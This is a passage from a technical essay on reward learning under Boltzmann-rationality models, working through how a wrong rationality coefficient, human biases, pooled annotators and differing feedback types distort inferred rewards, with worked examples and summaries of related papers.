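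The size of an error in predicted behaviour is a poor guide to the damage it does, unless we also know which changes in the reward would explain it. Assuming β̂ = 0.1 when β* = 1 lowers the predicted probability of the better option from 73.1% to 52.5%, but does no harm if the learner can rescale the reward. Skalse and Abate's swap of preferences changes behaviour by only half a percentage point but reverses the preference.

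### Mistakes reveal how much people care

Even a learner with the right model and the right coefficient can find the size of a reward gap hard to infer, because small inaccuracies in the observed choices can turn into large errors in the reward. How large depends on β. For a gap of 1, the information that one comparison gives about the gap is

β² · p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of choosing the better option. Statisticians call this the Fisher information, and it is the same expression as the curvature in Theorem 3. With n comparisons, the variance of a good estimate is about 1 divided by n times the information.

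| β | Probability of the better choice | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Inferred gap if the better option's share is one point lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,100 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 | 0.46 |

People reveal little about the size of the gap in reward between two options if they choose almost at random, because their preferences barely affect their choices, or if they almost never err, because they pick the better option whether the gap is large or small. For a gap of 1, the most informative person has a β of about 2.4 and errs about once in 12 comparisons.

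The figure of 22,000 is only a rough guide. That many comparisons contain one mistake on average, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none. If they contain none, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes the choices more probable.

The last column shows the effect of a slight departure from the model. Suppose the person with β = 10 also presses the wrong button one time in 100. The learner then infers a gap of 0.46 instead of 1, because the Boltzmann model with β = 10 predicts that many mistakes only when the options are fairly close in value. The same slip hardly affects the inference about a person with β = 1.

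*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) similarly finds that when a learner can choose whom to ask, the most rational teacher isn't always the best choice, because a teacher's mistakes show how much better one option is than another. But if the learner doesn't yet know which option is better, a more rational teacher (one with a higher β) is more informative because they settle that quickly. The paper also proves that random questions to Boltzmann-rational teachers eventually reveal the true reward weights, as long as every β is positive and finite. Ghosal and colleagues find that the best type of feedback also depends on β. Demonstrations provide the most information when people are highly rational, and comparisons gain an advantage when people err more.

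The amount of information about which option is better depends on the person's β*, and correcting β̂ does not increase it. In the earlier example of 73 choices out of 100, a learner with β̂ = 1 infers a gap of about 1 with a standard error of 0.23, and a learner with β̂ = 0.1 infers a gap of about 10 with a standard error of 2.3. The lower β̂ magnifies the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so both estimates are 4.4 standard errors above zero and the two learners have equally good evidence about which option is better.

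## When people are biased and not merely noisy

In most of the earlier examples the person had a true coefficient β*, and the learner's only mistake was to assume a different one. Real people have no such number. They put off unpleasant work and overrate their chances, and they do so regularly, which random noise does not describe. A designer who models them as Boltzmann-rational still has to pick a β̂, although no value is correct. (The worked examples are again original calculations.)

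### The best-fitting coefficient

The closest substitute for β* is the best-fitting coefficient, the β whose predictions come nearest to the person's behaviour under a known reward. Ghosal and colleagues find it by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. For a softmax over fixed values, the minimum lies where the model earns the same average reward as the person:

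Σ p̂(c) · r(c) = Σ p*(c) · r(c).

The best-fitting β therefore reflects how much reward a person loses through mistakes, but not which mistakes they make. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2, and someone always takes B. They earn 1 each time, which is what random choice would earn on average. So the best fit is β = 0, which treats their choices as random even though they are perfectly predictable.

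The best fit can also change with the reward. In the earlier gate and garden example, walking on to the prize of 5 is worth 4.5 at the true discount factor of 0.9. A short-sighted person who discounts at 0.5 values it at 2.5. They choose by applying the Boltzmann rule, with a coefficient of 1, to these distorted values.

| Prize at the gate | True advantage of walking on | Advantage as the person sees it | How often they walk on | Best-fitting β |
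|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 37.8% | −0.33 (0 if β can't be negative) |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% | 5 |

When the gate prize is 5, the person's bias pushes them towards the option that is better anyway, so they look highly rational. The same bias makes them choose the worse option most of the time when the prize is 3.

If the learner knows everything except the value of the gate prize, which is 3, and watches this person indefinitely, it infers a value of 4.5 + 0.5/β̂. The estimate gets worse as β̂ falls, from 4.6 at β̂ = 5 to 5 at β̂ = 1 and 7 at β̂ = 0.2. It is above 4.5 for every positive β̂, so the learner wrongly recommends stopping. A learner that assumes the person's actual discount factor of 0.5, with β̂ = 1, infers exactly 3.

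More data doesn't help, and Villin and colleagues show that the same holds whenever a nearby but false reward explains an expert's behaviour perfectly.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the damage from assuming Boltzmann rationality across many kinds of bias. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

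V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

Each bias changes one part of it.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with a softmax-weighted average | Errs at random |
| Probabilities P | Exaggerate or flatten the differences between them | Over- or underestimates their control over events |
| Probabilities P | Give more weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones | Optimist or pessimist |
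| Reward r | Compress large gains and losses, and rescale losses | Feels losses more or less than gains |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replace it with a rule that favours the highest single reward | Cares about the most intense moment |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it, plan only a few steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sighted |

The main test used 20 random tasks, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner's score was its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, so lower is better. If all 64 candidates are equally likely, a learner that ignores the data scores 4.16.

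When the learner knew the correct bias, its log loss varied somewhat from one bias to another. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with β̂ = 10 for everyone raised the loss by far more than this variation. The loss could then be higher than if the learner had ignored the person and kept its prior. The wrong model also caused a large loss in a simulation of a car merging into traffic.

But the comparison combines two errors. The Boltzmann model is the wrong kind for these people, and β̂ = 10 makes the learner extremely confident in it. Chan and colleagues don't report how much of the loss a lower β̂ would have prevented.

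In one example, a person moves through a 5 by 5 gridworld of slippery ice with some holes and two reward squares. Each reward is worth between 0 and 4, giving 25 possible combinations. The person is short-sighted and plans at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and head for it. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer this even when it is false.

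Suppose the bottom reward is 1 and the top reward is 4, there are no holes or slipping, and each journey is a single choice between the two rewards. Each of the 25 combinations starts with a probability of 4%.

| Learner's model | Belief in the true rewards after 1 journey | After 20 identical journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted person | 5% | 5% |
| Boltzmann, β̂ = 0.1 | 3.4% | 0.04% |
| Boltzmann, β̂ = 1 | 0.4% | practically 0 |
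| Boltzmann, β̂ = 10 | less than 1 in 100 trillion | practically 0 |

Under the correct model, we can infer only that the bottom reward is above 0, because the person's behaviour contains no information about a reward they can't see. The Boltzmann models treat every journey as further evidence against the top reward. With β̂ = 0.1, this does almost no harm after one journey, but after 20 the model has nearly ruled out the true rewards.

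An inexact model of the bias can still help. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor for someone who plans only a few steps ahead, or the reverse. In the gate example, the person's true discount factor is 0.5, and a learner that assumes 0.6 infers a prize of 3.5 instead of 3. With β̂ = 1, any assumed discount factor below 0.8 leads to the right decision.

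### What a fitted coefficient can repair

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether tuning β̂ could make up for not knowing the bias. Like the person at the gate, their simulated people apply the Boltzmann rule with a coefficient of 1 to distorted values. Default again sets β̂ = 1 and Fitted uses the best-fitting value from calibration, but Oracle is now given the exact bias.

With demonstrations, Fitted had lower regret than Default for short-sighted people and for people who focus on extreme moments. For optimists and pessimists, it did no better than Default, and regret rose as the bias grew stronger. Even where Fitted improved on Default, its regret was often well above Oracle's. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on extremes, regret was 0.37 for Default, 0.11 for Fitted and 0.05 for Oracle, with standard errors of about 0.1.

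The benefit also depended on the type of feedback. Fitting helped substantially when short-sighted people compared two paths, but only over a narrower range of short-sightedness, because even Oracle could not recover the reward well outside that range. For emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not significant. In the driving simulator, fitting helped with both short-sighted and extreme-focused drivers.

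Part of the gain came from a lower β̂. Default came closer to Fitted and Oracle when Ghosal and colleagues lowered its coefficient to 0.5 for short-sighted demonstrations, and fell further behind when they raised it to 5. With five demonstrations per trial, this result resembles the first column of the gridworld table, where a low β̂ leaves the learner close to its prior.

To find out why fitting worked for some biases, they ran two checks with unlimited simulated data:

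- **Transfer:** does the best-fitting β stay the same when the reward changes? It varied little for short-sighted people and more for optimists, so a value calibrated on one reward suits another less well if the person is an optimist. (The gate shows that short-sightedness can also make it vary widely. The gridworld rewards all have the same length, which probably narrows the range.)
- **Fit:** does any candidate reward, combined with the Boltzmann model, reproduce the biased behaviour closely? For short-sighted people some did. For extreme optimists and pessimists none did.

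At a discount factor of 0.1, Fitted passed both checks, since β̂ transferred well and the model fitted well, but it still had higher regret than Oracle. Nearly all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well, so the learner could not pick out the true one. With extreme-focused people too, β̂ varied least at some of the settings in which Fitted did worse than Oracle.

A learner needs the true reward to fit the person's behaviour better than the alternatives do, and a good overall fit doesn't show that it does. At the gate, the true reward fits worse than a false one. A prize of 5 with β̂ = 1 predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, while the true prize of 3 predicts that they walk on more than half the time, whatever positive β̂ the learner uses. Hong and colleagues' simulated biases did little damage when they changed behaviour only slightly, but at the gate the designer can't detect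 the mistake from errors in predicted behaviour, because the fitted Boltzmann model makes none.

### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also collected feedback from seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the same kind of gridworld. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the agent keep moving in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Comparisons were easy because people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

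Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers inferred each reward function from its own feedback, using a β̂ fitted to the feedback for the other four. They compared the fitted β̂ with β̂ = 1 across the resulting 35 trials.

| Feedback | Result of fitting β̂ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
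| Learner chooses between the two | better | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little for a fitted coefficient to correct.

These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because 35 trials from seven people are not 35 independent observations. If we count only whether each person's results improved, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.016, which requires all seven to improve. If six improved, it would be 0.125.

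The study makes it plausible that β̂ = 1 is a bad assumption for an awkward interface, but it provides much less evidence about bias. Fumbling with arrow keys under time pressure may be closer to noise than to short-sightedness or optimism, and the participants pursued rewards printed on the screen, not their own preferences.

### A separate coefficient for each comparison

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses β̂ to counter bias in the training of language models. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former activist, and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, though the first cannot be more likely than the second. If annotators prefer answers that contain such mistakes, a model trained on their preferences learns to make them too.

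The method gives each comparison its own coefficient. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability b that the answer the annotator preferred reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

β̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(k · (b − t))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how abruptly β̂ falls around it. On the larger dataset k is 30 and t is 0.4, so β̂ is 0.95 for b = 0.3 and 0.05 for b = 0.5. A reward model learns from the comparisons with these coefficients, and reinforcement learning then trains a language model to give answers that score well.

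Horter and colleagues used two existing sets of questions that can lead people to biased answers, one with 205 questions on eight biases and the other with about 29,000 on 29 biases. Each question came with a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated annotators instead of using human labels, usually marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons.

On the larger set, the language model Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. The results after training depended on the mix of labels.

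| Correct to biased labels | Correct answers with β̂ = 1 | With a separate β̂ for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixed β̂ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, and neither did random values. The rescaling identity explains why the fixed values failed. If three labels in four favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.1/β̂ in favour of that answer, so it ranks first for any positive β̂. If each label has its own coefficient, the correct answer ranks first when its label's coefficient is more than three times that of each biased label. Coefficients of 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for each biased label easily meet that condition.

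A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, hardly changed. On the smaller question set, the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for the fixed coefficients. It scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model, but this difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

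The judge has to look at the chosen answer, not just the question. When Horter and colleagues based β̂ only on whether the situation invites bias, accuracy on the smaller set fell to 9.4%. This is expected because the correct and biased labels for a question then get the same coefficient, so the majority label wins again.

Much of the success therefore depends on the judge. Training with separate coefficients beat training with β̂ = 1 by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge didn't make things worse, but they compared it with a model that had almost entirely adopted the biased answers. An untrained model would probably have done better on those four.

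Each pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that can identify the biased answer can also identify the correct one. The experiments don't include a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so we can't tell how much the simulated human labels contributed. On the larger set, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples per bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were systematically wrong. Real annotators' preferences often have no correct answer to check against, so a judge that discounts their choices could override what they actually want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

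### A lower β̂ or a better model of the bias

A low β̂ gives some protection against an unidentified bias, because it stops the learner from drawing strong conclusions from a few choices. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β together with the person's objective, and use a low value as a warning. If someone keeps pushing the robot's arm towards the table and the robot has no concept of distance from the table, none of its candidate objectives explains the pushes well. The inferred β is then low, so the robot relies less on its interpretation. But Bobu and colleagues concede that the robot may instead find an objective that explains the pushes fairly well, and mistake the remaining discrepancy for slight noise.

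The protection also wears off when the person repeats the same mistake, as in the 20 journeys. The Boltzmann model treats errors as independent, so it counts each repetition as new evidence. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day.

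In Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative, the person picks a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(β · J(π)), and then sticks to it. Someone who has taken the longer route for four days is therefore likely to take it on the fifth. In the two-player cooking game Overcooked, this model predicted real people far better than the Boltzmann model did. Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that the reward was known, so they didn't test whether their model also improves inferred rewards. It plausibly would in the gridworld example, since 20 identical journeys would be little more evidence about the reward than one.

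Treating a bias as noise can also throw away information. In Chan and colleagues' merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whether or not they valued speed highly. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly, and merged normally otherwise. An observer with the right model of the driver could get about half of the information needed to identify the preference from the short-sighted driver's behaviour, but almost none from the far-sighted driver's.

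It is hard to know which bias to correct. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A noise model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that wrongly assumes the student is short-sighted might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

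Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They used a neural network to model how a person plans, and tested it on 12 kinds of simulated people, half of whom also chose noisily. Learning the bias from 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards obtained 89.5% of the possible reward, while assuming Boltzmann rationality obtained 79.7%. But using the network instead of an exact planner reduced the reward obtained for a perfectly rational person from 98.1% to 86.9%.

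The same exact planner, which did not account for bias, obtained about 96% with two kinds of people who discount hyperbolically but choose without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring a bias can do little harm when the person eventually reaches the best location anyway, because the machine then only has to learn where that is. A designer with few observations and no idea which way people err has good reason to keep β̂ low. If the same choice recurs many times and people keep getting it wrong, even a rough model of the bias is worth more.

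## One coefficient for several people, situations or feedback types

Rescaling the reward can make up for a wrong β̂ only if a single true coefficient lies behind all the data. Few datasets meet this condition. Several people usually contribute, they find some questions harder than others, and they may give more than one type of feedback. A learner that uses one β̂ for everything can then rank the options wrongly, even if everyone is Boltzmann-rational, everyone wants the same thing and the data never run out. (The worked examples are again original calculations.)

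### Two judges with the same values

Suppose options A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 3. A careful judge with β = 4 compares A with B, and a noisy judge with β = 0.5 compares A with C. The learner assumes β̂ = 1 for both and sees unlimited answers.

| Comparison | Judge's β | True gap | Better option chosen | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 4 | 1 | 98.2% | 4 |
| A with C | 0.5 | 3 | 81.8% | 1.5 |

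The learner infers that B is worth 4 and C is worth 1.5, so it ranks B above C. A machine that acts on this ranking loses 2 units of reward each time it chooses between B and C. More answers increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking. Its model also predicts both judges' answers perfectly, so the error can't be detected from those answers.

Choosing a different β̂ doesn't correct the ranking, because the inferred rewards are 4/β̂ and 1.5/β̂, and the first is always larger. The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of the two coefficients (here 8) exceeds the ratio of the two reward gaps (here 3).

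Knowing which judge gave which answer isn't enough either. From the careful judge's answers, the learner can infer only that the judge's coefficient times the value of B is 4, and from the noisy judge's, only that their coefficient times the value of C is 1.5. If the noisy judge also compares A with B, the learner can see that the careful judge's log odds on that question are 8 times as large, and work out that C is worth three times as much as B.

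### When both judges answer every question

The reversal also depends on which judge answers about which pairs. If each judge instead gives half of the answers about every pair, a learner that ignores who answered fits the average of the judges' choice probabilities, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability.

| True gap | Careful judge | Noisy judge | Pooled | Inferred gap with β̂ = 1 |
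|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 51.2% | 55.6% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 62.2% | 80.2% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 81.8% | 90.9% | 2.30 |

Pooling judgments from two people makes the learner underestimate large reward gaps relative to small ones. The last gap is 30 times the first, but the learner infers that it is only about 10 times as large. When two options have similar rewards, the pooled choices look like those of one person whose coefficient is the average of the two judges' coefficients. When the rewards are far apart, nearly all the mistakes come from the noisy judge, and the learner takes them as a sign that the gap is modest.

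The inferred reward gaps are also inconsistent. B beats A by 1.40 and C beats B by 1.86, so C should beat A by 3.26, but the inferred gap is 2.30. No reward function fits all three gaps, and the best compromise gives B a value of 1.2 and C a value of 2.8.

The fitted rewards still rank the three options correctly. If every pair comes up equally often and the learner fits a separate reward for each option, the fitted rewards rank options by how many comparisons they win. A better option wins more often against any opponent, whichever judge answers, so the ranking is right for any mix of positive coefficients. The full policy ordering is still wrong, because the learner prefers B to a gamble with a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of A. It values the gamble at 1.12, but the gamble is actually worth 1.2 and B is worth 1.

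### Care that varies from state to state

One person can also be careful in some states and careless in others. Skalse and Abate's theorem on optimal policies implies that a learner still finds the best policy if it models this person's choices as a softmax over optimal values with a single β̂, because the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one.

A learner that assumes one rationality coefficient for every situation may not recover the full ordering of policies. For example, a person at a gate can stop, which is worth 3, or walk on to a garden and choose between prizes of 5 and 1, discounted by 0.9. If the person is careful at the gate (β = 2) but distracted in the garden (β = 0.25), they walk on 95.3% of the time and then take the large prize 73.1% of the time. A learner with β̂ = 1 infers that walking on is better than stopping by 3 instead of 1.5, and that the large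 prize is better than the small one by 1 instead of 4. It therefore ranks walking on to take the small prize above stopping, although stopping is worth 3 and the discounted small prize only 0.9.

The learner correctly infers that the best policy is to walk on and take the large prize. But it estimates that walking on and taking the small prize is better than stopping by 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, when it is actually worse by 2.1. This error matters when the best policy is unavailable. If somebody else takes the large prize, the learner walks on when it should stop at the gate.

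The two-judge example could also describe one person who compares A with B attentively in one room and A with C carelessly in another. The theorem does not rule out a mistake here, because it assumes the learner can assign a separate reward to every step in every state. A learner that must give B the same value in every room can't do this, and it will choose B in a third room where the options are B and C and it has never watched anyone choose. Most practical systems share rewards across states through features or a neural network, because otherwise they would learn nothing about situations they haven't observed.

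Letting the coefficient depend on the state allows rationality to vary between situations. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a model in which the probability of a path depends on the sum of β(s) times the cost of each state s along it. This model cannot distinguish a state where the person is careless from one where little is at stake, because only the product of β(s) and the cost affects behaviour. Lerner points out that data from a single person cannot determine which of the model's two sets of parameters describes the reward and which describes the carelessness.

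Lerner infers the reward from several people who share a goal but are careless in different places, treating it as the factor common to all their behaviour. This works only if the coefficients and the costs both follow a restricted pattern, such as Lerner's weighted sums of features. If each person could have any coefficient in any state, doubling the cost of one state and halving everyone's coefficient there would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. Lerner recovered the right parameters in a small simulated gridworld but did not complete the planned experiments with data from 88 human players of Overcooked.

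### People who are still learning

How carefully people choose can also change over time, since they get better at a task as they practise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone discover what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. The observer sees the viewer's choices but not the rewards the viewer experiences.

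In the first model, the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by picking the viewer's latest choice as the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this strategy loses at most 1 more in total than the viewer.

But no strategy is guaranteed to reveal more than which option is best. Someone who has watched only thrillers from the start might love thrillers and dislike everything else, or might like every genre equally. Any preference the observer infers between comedies and westerns comes from its own assumptions, including β̂.

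In the second model, the viewer's coefficient is fixed, and their beliefs about the rewards start out wrong but gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often the viewer picks each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the observer's error by the sum of two terms, one for the limited number of choices and one for the viewer's early misconceptions.

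The second term is an error that remains even when β̂ is correct. Suppose one option is better than another by 1, and a viewer with β = 2 chooses at random 50 times before learning this. After 50 more choices, the viewer has picked the better option in about 69% of all 100, and an observer with β̂ = 2 infers a gap of 0.40. After 1,000 choices in total, the inferred gap is 0.91. With a wrong β̂, the inferred gap would approach the true gap multiplied by β*/β̂, by the rescaling identity.

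Their guarantees for this model don't cover a coefficient that rises with practice. In that case, the order of the questions matters. If a person's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 4 during a session that starts by comparing A with C and ends by comparing A with B, the learner makes the same mistake as with the two judges. Shuffling the questions gives every pair the same mix of early and late answers, so the ranking of single options is safe for the reason given above.

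In Ghosal and colleagues' study, all seven people gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, so growing familiarity with the rewards may explain a little of the difference between the two feedback types. Participants had unlimited practice attempts beforehand, which probably kept this effect small.

### Annotators of language-model answers

Reward models for language models usually learn from the pooled labels of many annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a preference dataset with separate labels from ordinary crowdworkers and screened domain experts. Using one group's labels instead of the other's changes about half of the decisions on individual items, but it ranks the evaluated language models in exactly the same order.

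Both findings could arise if the two groups wanted the same things and differed only in reliability. If everyone picks the better answer 60% of the time on close items, two independent labels for the same item differ 48% of the time by chance alone. Over thousands of items such errors average out, so the ranking of whole models stays the same. A reward model benefits less from this averaging because it learns from the individual labels.

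Other evidence points to differences in what annotators want. *PrefMoE* (2026) increases the number of annotators from 10 to 100 in simulated movement tasks while keeping the number of labelled pairs constant. Methods that fit one reward model to everybody get worse as the number of annotators grows. One of them filters out noisy labels, but this does little to prevent the decline, which suggests that noise isn't the main problem. The performance of a method that divides the labels among several specialised sub-models stays steady. It barely outperforms PrefMMT, the single-model method that declines most sharply, with 10 annotators, but does substantially better with 100.

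Even a single annotator may need more than one coefficient. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that trained annotators kept meeting pairs they could not judge with confidence, and that they may not be experts in every kind of maths and coding problem. Suppose annotators judge style with β = 4 and mathematical correctness with β = 0.5, and correctness is worth three times as much as style. These are the same numbers as in the example of the two judges, so a reward model with one β̂ would rate a polished wrong answer above a clumsy correct one.

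*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to unreliable annotators by multiplying each person's contribution to the training loss by a consistency score. The score measures how consistent their answers are over time and across changes in wording and order. This weighting helps when reliable and unreliable annotators label the same pairs, because it moves the pooled probabilities towards those of the reliable annotators.

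However, weighting the answers does not help with the two judges, because only the careful judge's answers determine the value of B and only the noisy judge's determine the value of C. If we cut the noisy judge's weight to a hundredth, the best-fitting rewards would still be 4 and 1.5. Weighting changes how much an answer counts without changing how the learner interprets it, which depends on the coefficient.

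In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate coefficient for each crowdworker together with the rewards. The coefficient is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for a spammer who clicks at random and −1 for an adversary who prefers the worse option. The predictions depend only on the product of the coefficient and the reward gap, so they fix the overall size of the rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the learner has to assume that honest workers outweigh adversaries in the data. They report that this method outperforms existing ones, especially when there are many spammers.

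Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the coefficient depend on information about the annotator, such as age or gender, but assume everyone shares one reward function. To separate the coefficient from the reward, they fix part of the formula for the coefficient in advance.

A single shared reward function is a strong assumption, and a good fit doesn't confirm it. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A by 1, the other 30% prefer answer B by 1, and everyone chooses with β = 1. A model with one reward function and two coefficients fits these data perfectly with coefficients of 1 and −1. The minority then appear irrational or hostile, although they report their preferences as reliably as the majority do. Liu and colleagues interpret coefficients at or below zero as non-expert or even adversarial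 behaviour, which is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for politics or humour.

### Why comparisons win when people err a lot

Differences between feedback types matter even more when the learner decides what to ask. Kaufmann and colleagues describe interactive feedback such as comparisons as much easier to give than demonstrations, because the person doesn't have to perform the task well. A bias can also affect one type of feedback but not another. Ghosal and colleagues note that someone with wrong ideas about how a robot moves will demonstrate badly but can still compare two finished paths.

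Ghosal and colleagues' learner picks the query with the highest expected information gain, which measures how much the answer should change its beliefs on average. They find that when people err a lot, comparisons between two paths are more informative than demonstrations, even if the person is equally rational in both. This may seem surprising, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths.

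For example, suppose a person wants to travel north, south, east or west, and the learner considers the four equally likely. A trip in the desired direction is worth 1, a trip in the opposite direction −1 and a trip to either side 0. There are also 16 short walks, each worth 0 to everyone. In a demonstration, the person picks from all 20 options. In a comparison, they pick from two trips that the learner selects.

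| β for both types | Information from a demonstration | Information from the best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 bits | 0.0036 bits |
| 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 0.94 bits |

At β = 0.1, about four demonstrations in five are short walks, which reveal nothing. A comparison leaves out the short walks and offers two trips that differ as much as possible, such as north and south. At β = 5, the person nearly always takes the trip they want, so a demonstration provides close to the 2 bits needed to identify one direction out of four. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it can provide at most 1 bit. In this example, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons at about β = 2.6.

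Ghosal and colleagues analyse a similar but more elaborate example, with a crossover near β = 1. It also includes a drawback of comparisons. If the reward can vary in many independent ways, the learner may ask about one that doesn't matter to this person, who will then answer at random.

Underestimating rationality can do harm when the learner chooses which feedback to request, although it is often the safer error when the learner only interprets answers. Suppose the true β in the example is 5 and the learner assumes 1. It predicts that comparing north with south will give more information than a demonstration, so it asks for the comparison and gets about 0.5 bits instead of the 1.7 it would have gotten from a demonstration. Using the correct β afterwards to interpret the answer doesn't recover the missing information.

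### Asking the wrong question or misreading the answer

To separate these two effects, Ghosal and colleagues had the learner choose queries with either the correct coefficients or a default, and interpret the answers with either one. They ran all four combinations in their gridworld.

In the main test, the true coefficient β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct coefficients was particularly important when choosing queries. The default makes demonstrations look much more useful than they are and comparisons much less useful. In the compass example, a comparison at β = 10 provides over a thousand times as much information as a demonstration at β = 0.1.

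Once the learner asks for comparisons, interpreting them with β̂ = 1 underestimates the person's rationality, but this does little harm when there are few answers. Combining many comparisons with many demonstrations under the same default would be riskier. The learner would inflate the reward gaps behind the comparisons tenfold and shrink those behind the demonstrations tenfold, so the two types of feedback would imply reward scales that differ by a factor of 100.

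A second test reversed the result. The true coefficients were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The default of 10 was too high for every type, but it still led the learner to ask mostly for demonstrations, the most rational type in this test. The damage came from interpreting the demonstrations, because the learner treated ordinary mistakes as nearly impossible. In a third test, the default was again too high for every type, but comparisons were the most rational. Using the correct coefficients to choose queries was then very important, and using them to interpret the answers mattered more than in the main test.

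These tests don't show that one of the two uses of β̂ is always more sensitive. A learner can ask sensible questions with a default that is far too high, as long as the default preserves the order of the feedback types by usefulness, but it wastes questions if even a cautious default changes that order. The study with seven people fits this account, since fitting β̂ separately for each type helped most clearly when the learner could choose between types.

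A learner that assumes the same β̂ for every teacher has no reason to prefer one teacher's judgement to another's, so it can choose whom to ask only by cost. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) instead models teachers who differ in rationality, expertise and cost. Learners that chose when to ask and whom did better than the paper's baselines.

Ignoring these differences may also cancel the benefit of choosing questions carefully. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods that select comparisons on which the learner's current reward estimates disagree. With simulated labels that always favour the better path, the paper's own method usually matched or beat the others. With labels from crowdworkers, no method did better by selecting comparisons than by drawing them at random, and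 none predicted the labels well. The paper suggests that the crowd's mixed preferences may be the cause. Differences in reliability could also contribute, because the selected comparisons are often close, and a careless annotator's answers to close comparisons are barely better than chance.

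## From a wrong reward to a worse policy

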